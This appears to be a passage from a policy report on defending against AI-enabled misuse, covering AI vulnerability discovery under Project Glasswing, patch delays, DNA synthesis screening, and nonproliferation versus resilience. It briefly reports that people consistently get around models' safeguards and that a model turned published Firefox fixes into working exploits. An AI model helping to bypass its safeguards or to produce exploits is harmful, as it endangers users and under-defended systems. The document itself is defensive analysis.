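By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. The scans found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Security experts checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

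Repairs went much more slowly. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it to the project's maintainers and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly. But it acknowledged that it was adding to the load on maintainers who were already overwhelmed, and some of them asked it to slow down.

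The November figures started an argument about whether the programme was working. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, calls the number of fixes a "staggering failure". The result looks very different depending on which flaws are counted.

| Date and group | Flaws | Confirmed fixes | Share fixed |
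|---|---|---|---|
| May, serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 2 November, everything the AI had flagged | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| 2 November, findings on Anthropic's public list | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |
| Late November, flaws in Anthropic's disclosure programme | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The 0.6% is a poor measure of repair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The public list is also incomplete. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), it leaves out everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes on the list. The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The jump from 217 to 629 within a month may partly reflect Anthropic updating its records in batches.

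Even 12% is low after almost eight months. VulnCheck's criticism of the trend is harder to answer, because Anthropic's list gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

VulnCheck also notes that criminals are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws in time, so the low number doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated.

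*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how, in October, Anthropic began sending AI bug reports that no human had reviewed to open-source projects that opted in. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves volunteers to check them. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Other projects may benefit more, since experts have already examined curl's code for years.

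Companies that own their code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used a less capable public model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic credits this speed largely to companies repairing their own code. The main shortage is of people with the time and authority to make the changes.

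### Getting the fix onto people's machines

A published fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had listed as already exploited by criminals, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year. ActiveState, which sells software security services, puts the average time to fix a critical flaw at over 60 days.

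An average lag of four to seven months may not give the slowest organisations enough time to update their software. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, a water company may wait for a planned shutdown, and a small firm may have nobody responsible for installing updates. WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts in 2017, two months after the fix came out. Britain's National Audit Office found that all the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

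Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 systems, of which 100 have nobody to maintain them. A closed model finds the flaw on the day the model is released, and an open model can find it four months later. Defenders need two months to confirm the flaw and publish a fix, which leaves two months to install it. If owners patch 30% of the remaining maintained systems each month, the number of unpatched maintained systems falls from 900 to 630 after one month and 441 after two. Including the 100 unmaintained systems, 541 of the 1,000, or 54%, are still exposed when the capability becomes public.

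More generally:

exposed share = u + (1 − u) × (1 − p)^(L − d)

Here L is the lag in months, d is the time it takes to produce a fix, p is the share of unpatched but maintained systems that owners patch each month, and u is the share nobody maintains. The formula applies when the fix arrives before the lag ends. With u at 10% and d at two months, it gives these results:

| Patched each month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
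|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% exposed | 63% | 41% |
| 30% | 54% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 33% | 13% | 10% |

The middle row is close to the speed Verizon measured, which was half of the flaws fixed in 55 days, or about 32% a month. If that rate stayed constant, only 1% would still be open after a year. The real figure of 8% suggests that some systems get updates very late or not at all.

For maintained systems, only the difference between L and d matters, so producing a fix a month sooner helps as much as delaying open models by a month. If no fix exists when the lag ends, every affected system is exposed. In late November, most of the flaws in Anthropic's disclosure programme still had no confirmed fix.

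The formula is also optimistic, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With $1,000 of computing, the model produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Firefox has paid staff and automatic updates, so the danger should last much longer for software that users have to update by hand.

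Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws from the usual 90 days to 30 days in January 2027. The shorter deadline may push maintainers to produce fixes sooner. But if they miss it, or if users are slow to install the fix, attackers could learn the details while many systems are still exposed.

### Defensive uses, from fraud checks to proofs

Defenders can use the same models for more than finding old bugs. Many Glasswing partners now check new code with Mythos Preview before releasing it, so fewer flaws reach users. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had broken into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Kovacs reports that Anthropic has also recruited 11 security firms to bring its models to the defenders of industrial systems.

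Open models help defenders too, including those Anthropic hasn't admitted to its programme. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

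Formal verification could reduce the need to keep up with attackers. It uses a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, to show that a program has a certain property on every input the proof covers, whereas testing only shows that the program works on the inputs someone tried. Even an attacker with a better AI model can't find an input covered by the proof for which the property fails.

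Few projects have had the staff time to do this. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Many more projects could do it if AI models took over much of the work.

Even then, a proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. A program proven not to crash from memory errors, for example, could still contain other kinds of mistake, and a criminal could still log in with a stolen password. A less ambitious option is to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which are designed to prevent one common kind of flaw. Anthropic lists this among the uses of models like Mythos Preview.

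### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage. The case is fairly strong for software with an active owner. Defenders can see all of their own code, and companies in Glasswing had the best models first. One fix can protect millions of users, whereas an attacker still has to break into each target. If developers find most flaws before release, attackers will have fewer to find.

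Toner thinks a related argument, that defenders can always use the newest models against attackers with older ones, works only to some extent and in some cases. A newer model can find a flaw sooner, but a water company might still not install the fix.

Defenders also have to get through a difficult period first. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". In the essay *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, treats it as the moment when the risks started to materialise. Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, and expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Defenders at least know about a disclosed flaw, so the surge isn't itself a measure of harm.

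The argument for defenders is weakest for systems that nobody maintains. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let criminals run convincing copies of bank websites. The library's developers have fixed it, but a device may get the new version only if its manufacturer sends an update. Some manufacturers have gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, and many owners don't know which libraries their devices contain.

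An AI model could write a fix for a router that its manufacturer no longer supports, but many devices accept only updates the manufacturer has signed. AI therefore makes these devices easier to attack without making them much easier to repair. The harm can also reach people who keep their own software up to date, as it did when the Mirai attacks hit popular websites.

In the worked example, these devices are the 10% that remain exposed however long the lag is. Owners can reduce the risk by replacing old devices, disconnecting them from the internet or keeping them on a separate network. Anthropic likewise recommends measures that don't depend on any single fix arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second step at sign-in and detailed logs. But someone has to know a device exists before they can do any of this.

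## What the cases share, and planning for AI that cannot be contained

The capability remained in all nine cases. Police, companies and victims reduced the number of attempts, the chance that each one succeeded, or the damage it did.

| Case | Main measure | Factor it lowers | Size and length of effect | Displacement | Evidence that harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Filters and sender checks, with pressure on banks | Chance of success; attempts | Over 99.9% blocked at Gmail, by Google's count, for as long as the filters keep up | Quick for hosts and domains, slower for banks | Good for delivery, weak for money lost |
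| Ransomware | Backups and refusal to pay | Damage per success; criminals' income | Share of victims who paid fell from 63.8% to 28.8% in a year, but income fell 8% at most | Affiliates joined other gangs | Fairly good for payments, weak for total damage |
| DDoS for hire | Seizures and warnings | Attempts | 20–40% fewer attacks for up to six weeks, then no clear effect from the next wave | Small new sites took over | The best of the nine |
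| Known child abuse images | Hash-matching | Chance that an upload succeeds | Lasting on services that take part, but nobody has measured views | To new addresses and sites that don't scan | Good for finding copies, none for exposure |
| Intimate images | Removal on request | Damage per success | 25 of 25 test posts removed after copyright notices, none after nudity reports; lasts until someone reposts | To sites that ignore requests | One small experiment |
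| Nudify apps | Friction | Attempts | Public requests to Grok fell by over 90% within weeks; closing ten sites had no visible effect on demand | Likely, but hard to separate from growth | Weak |
| Synthetic media | Labels, watermarks and detectors | Chance of deceiving someone | Platforms labelled 33% of test posts in 2025 | To tools that add no marks | Good in tests, very weak in use |
| Sexual deepfakes | Prosecution | Attempts | 26% fewer recorded offences in ten months of 2026 | Unknown | Weak, since videos sent for review rose |
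| AI that finds software flaws | Early access for defenders | Chance of success | Four to seven months' head start, with about 12% of disclosed flaws fixed | Probably towards devices nobody maintains | Good for repairs, none for attacks prevented |

The biggest numbers in the table are mostly counts of activity, such as blocked emails or requests to a chatbot. The case with the best data, DDoS for hire, also has one of the shortest effects. The two may be connected, because weekly attack counts let researchers see the market recover. Nobody has a weekly count of people who view abuse images or lose money to voice-cloning scams, so a fading effect in those cases would be easy to miss.

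### Which conditions predict success

Seven conditions could explain why some measures worked better than others. Seven conditions drawn from nine cases can fit almost any pattern, so it helps to test each condition against the case that fits it worst.

Partial measures help most when the harm consists of many small, separate losses. A spam filter that misses one scam in 1,000 still prevents nearly all the losses. Of the cases in this report, AI that finds software flaws fits this condition least, because one flaw in a library like wolfSSL can expose billions of devices. Defenders who fix 90% of flaws may therefore remove much less than 90% of the danger.

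When offenders were cut off from a service they needed, the time it took to replace it mattered more than how few companies provided it. A few banks served most spam-advertised stores, and a lost merchant account was slow to replace. A few companies also host most nudify sites, but those sites can find a new host quickly, so nudify apps are the case least suited to this approach.

Hash-matching depends on harmful objects that recur, so newly made sexual deepfakes are the worst fit.

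Some offenders give up when a crime stops being easy or profitable. Public requests to Grok collapsed once it refused them, and few vDOS customers switched to Bitcoin when they could no longer pay through PayPal. Ransomware fits this pattern least, because attacks kept rising while fewer victims paid. Reducing the income from a crime deters offenders only if they then earn less than they spend or could earn elsewhere.

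Prosecution only works against offenders the police can find, such as a boy who makes fakes of his classmates. DDoS operators are a harder case because some started again after the authorities seized their sites.

Damage is easier to live with if someone can repair it. A company with good backups can restore its files after a ransomware attack. Of the cases here, the damage from intimate images is the hardest to repair, because deleting a picture doesn't make a victim's colleagues forget it.

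The last condition is that defenders can update quickly. Google, for example, can change Gmail's filters for everyone at once. AI flaw-finding is again the worst fit, because many devices have no one maintaining them.

Most of the clearer successes came from measures aimed at casual offenders or at resources that are slow to replace. Finding offenders has had more mixed results, because the people most important to a criminal market are often the most willing to start again.

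### Biological misuse fits badly

Biological misuse means using a pathogen or toxin to cause harm. In 1995, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 in a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Sarin is a chemical, so it harmed only the people it reached. A contagious pathogen can copy itself, so a small release could grow into an epidemic.

This doesn't meet the condition that the harms be many and small, and it barely meets most of the others. Someone who wants to kill at random may not care about profit. Police may take months to identify the person responsible, if they ever do. Nobody can reverse a death, and a new vaccine takes far longer to reach people than an update to a spam filter.

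AI has already made knowledge less of a barrier to attackers. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. But to build a weapon, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and defenders can act on those.

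### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely buy DNA by sending a company a sequence, the string of letters that specifies the molecule. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls synthetic DNA the most powerful chokepoint against biological threats. It says that almost every way to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA, and that a few suppliers and countries dominate the production of complex genes.

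In screening, the supplier generally verifies the customer's identity and uses software to compare the order with a list of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff investigate any match, and the supplier refuses and reports any order it can't account for. The method is much like hash-matching and shares its main weakness, which is that a list of known sequences is less useful against a new design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated protein designs to help suppliers recognise them. Like a watermark on a picture, it can identify only the output of tools that apply it.

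Nucleic acid synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus prompted private organisations to start working on safeguards. IFP concludes that after two decades of voluntary measures, there was too little screening and it was not effective enough. In a June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026), researchers and former White House officials called for a legal requirement.

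The United States issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. They must also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, only from certified suppliers. New synthesisers must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

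The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, will maintain the list of sequences and test suppliers with simulated suspicious orders. Under the earlier framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

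*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers or oblige anyone to replace benchtop machines already in use. NIST may also lack the money to do its part. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to everyone. One Senate proposal, described in the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, would cover every company that sells to American customers and require audits and adversarial tests.

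American rules can't bind a supplier that sells only abroad, though Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own efforts. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* proposes that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives 2030 as the target date. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, 72% of suppliers would stop it. The real protection would be higher if each refusal led to a police investigation, because an offender might get only one try. It would be much lower if offenders knew which suppliers were careless,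 so IFP wants to keep them uncertain about this.

### Finding and slowing an outbreak

If prevention fails, health authorities need to notice the outbreak. Disease surveillance combines reports from doctors with laboratory tests of patients and, in some places, sewage. If infections double every five days, authorities who detect the outbreak 20 days sooner face one-sixteenth as many cases when they begin to respond.

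The American system may not be able to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls it structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test that existing monitoring failed. Their plan combines prevention, detection and response with better ways to trace an attack to its source, so that attackers expect to fail and be punished.

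Protective equipment such as respirators reduces the number of people each patient infects. It can work before anyone has identified the pathogen, if the pathogen spreads through the air and hospitals and other essential workplaces have enough equipment in stock. Two partial measures can together end an outbreak that either alone would only slow. If each infected person infects 2.5 others, an outbreak of 100 cases produces about 950,000 new infections in its tenth round. A measure that cuts transmission by 40% lowers the 2.5 to 1.5, and the tenth round has about 5,800. A second measure of the same strength lowers it to 0.9, and the tenth round has about 35.

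Vaccines take longer. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce this to 100 days. People would still depend on equipment, distancing and medicines governments had stockpiled during those 100 days, and factories would then need time to make enough doses.

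Current rules focus mostly on screening, but the other layers also protect against natural epidemics. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening was only one of many tools, and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

### What a 90% cut leaves behind

Suppose thieves commit 10,000 thefts a year, each costing the victim $2,000, and a new measure prevents 90% of them. Annual losses fall from $20 million to $2 million. If the thefts are independent, the number left will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100 every year. Insurers can plan for that and compensate the victims.

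Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people, and a measure cuts the chance by 90%, to 1%. Expected deaths also fall by 90%, from 1 million a year to 100,000. But the 100,000 is an average. In 99 years out of 100 nobody dies, and in the other year 10 million people do.

The chance of at least one such epidemic in 20 years falls from 88% to 18%. That is a very good reason to adopt the measure, but few people would call an 18% chance of 10 million deaths a solved problem. A response that instead made the epidemic 90% smaller would still leave 1 million people dead.

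Officials would also struggle to tell whether the measure worked. Police would notice within weeks if thefts fell by 90%. But a country would have a 59% chance of going five years without an epidemic at the old risk and a 95% chance at the new one, so officials could infer little about the risk from a quiet period. They would have to rely on drills and tests of individual defences.

Risk also depends on how many people have the capability, so its spread can cancel out a very good defence. Suppose the 1% annual risk comes from a single group able to attempt an attack, and an open-weight model then gives nine more groups the same ability. If each group has an independent 1% chance of success per year, the annual risk climbs back to 9.6%.

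### Nonproliferation or resilience

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite this kind of danger to argue that governments should stop some AI capabilities from spreading. They think everyone should have a technology if it helps defenders more than attackers, but governments should limit it if it favours attackers and the harm is catastrophic. They consider the choice debatable when a technology favours attackers but does only localised harm. Most of the nine cases belong in that last group.

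They put biology among the capabilities to limit, because a pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure. They also include attacks on critical infrastructure, because its operators are often slow to install fixes.

Their proposal has three parts:

- Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, using export licences, inspections and chips that report their location.
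- AI companies would protect the weights of dangerous models from thieves and from employees who want to publish them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can realistically keep out a superpower, so they aim to stop terrorists.
- AI companies would also build in safeguards that detect and refuse harmful requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University prefer resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. It is their main approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

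The journalist Derek Thompson replied that AI may be normal in its economic effects but not in its dangers. AI can gain capabilities that even its developers didn't expect, and these could make it dangerous in many areas at once. On this view, governments may need extraordinary rules to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan quote and answer Thompson's argument in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle "because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear controls could restrict enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would need increasingly strict measures, from licensing models to banning open weights and perhaps restricting researchers' travel. A single breakthrough that lowered training costs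 could still defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

The history of computer security also supports Kapoor and Narayanan. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and adopted automatic bug-finding tools that had long outperformed unaided humans. Anyone could download those tools, but defenders often benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better. They admit that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds knocking major shopping sites offline.

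This precedent is fairly persuasive for software with an active owner, but less so for hospitals and power grids. The slow repairs after Claude Mythos Preview suggest that finding flaws faster doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that organisations like hospitals and grid operators are under-defended, and they want governments to pay for help.

Their argument is weakest on biology, where their own first recommendation is better screening of DNA orders. Such screening also depends heavily on one chokepoint, even if it is less intrusive than controlling AI models. Relying on a chokepoint therefore isn't enough reason to reject a defence. A chokepoint should be judged by how long it would hold, how much it would burden legitimate users and whether other defences would remain if it failed.

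Judged that way, chip controls look weak as a permanent barrier to a fixed capability, because the computing it needs keeps getting cheaper, but they may still delay its spread. Thompson's point about surprises also supports some delay, since nobody can prepare for a capability that hasn't yet been recognised, though it doesn't show that governments can sustain the delay for years.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, and they think testing before release could give defenders time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defensive technology should spread widely. They still disagree about cases where defence is slow and failure would be catastrophic. In those cases, the argument for withholding is stronger, provided that someone uses the extra time.

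In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against harms from AI. They call current efforts "uneven and largely untested", and what works in one country may not suit another. They group the measures by whether they help society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For biological attacks, examples are DNA screening, early detection, stockpiled medicines and stronger international rules.

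Separate systems can also fail together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital's good plan for a cyberattack could fail if it relies on a telephone network that is also down. Funding is still modest, too. Industry-linked programmes have announced tens of millions of dollars, less than the damage from some single ransomware attacks.

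### A planning sequence

The cases suggest an order in which a government or company could prepare for an AI capability it expects to spread. For example, a hypothetical model could let an untrained person make 1,000 phone calls at once, each asking for money in the cloned voice of the recipient's relative.

1. **Fix the capability.** Planners should write down the task, the user's skill and the cost. "AI fraud" is too vague to prepare for, while "1,000 convincing calls for $100 by someone with no training" is specific enough to test. It also stays useful when a new model comes out.

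2. **Trace what misuse still needs.** The fraudster has the voices but still needs recordings of the relatives, a way to place the calls, victims who believe them and bank accounts to receive the money.

3. **Find the chokepoints.** For each need, planners should ask how many firms supply it and how long a replacement takes. Phone numbers are probably cheap to replace. Bank accounts are harder, and banks could hold a customer's first large payment to a new recipient for 24 hours, which gives the customer time to ring the relative back.

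4. **Act before release.** If open-weight models arrive four to seven months after the leading closed one, and banks need nine months to introduce the hold, they must start two to five months before the closed model appears. They therefore need forecasts, and they need AI companies to warn them early. A rehearsal with staff posing as fraudsters would show whether customers can talk a bank clerk out of the delay.

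5. **Measure the harm.** Some banks could introduce the hold a few months before others, so that researchers can compare their customers' losses. The researchers should also check whether fraudsters move to gift cards or cryptocurrency, and keep checking for at least a year.

6. **Decide whether the defences are good enough.** Suppose the model would raise annual fraud losses from $100 million to $500 million, and the hold brings them down to $200 million. The spread of the model still costs $100 million a year, which a government might accept in return for cheap translation and better tools for disabled people.

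Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, supports judging AI this way, by its benefits minus the damage. Jackson expects many AI incidents that cost millions or billions of dollars without being catastrophes, and points out that enough of them could cancel the gains. But a simple total doesn't show who loses money and who gains, and retired people could lose their savings while software companies collect the benefits. Victims in a country whose banks have no hold would also get no protection, even though anyone there could download the model.

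Subtraction is a poor guide when one successful attack could kill millions. Downstream measures are too weak to justify letting a capability spread if defenders have not shown in realistic tests that they can stop most attempts, they could not contain a successful one, and wider access would let far more people try. Biological misuse currently comes close to meeting all three conditions, because DNA screening still has large gaps, vaccines take months, and AI is making expertise easier to get.

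Planners should also consider the combined risk from multiple releases. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each one seems acceptable. Ten releases that each raise the existing risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer who is unsure about releasing a model has a good reason to wait. But researchers and patients may go without useful tools in the meantime, and another developer may release an equivalent model anyway. If that is likely to happen in six months, withholding the model delays the capability's spread by six months at most. The value of that delay depends on what suppliers, hospitals and governments can finish before then.
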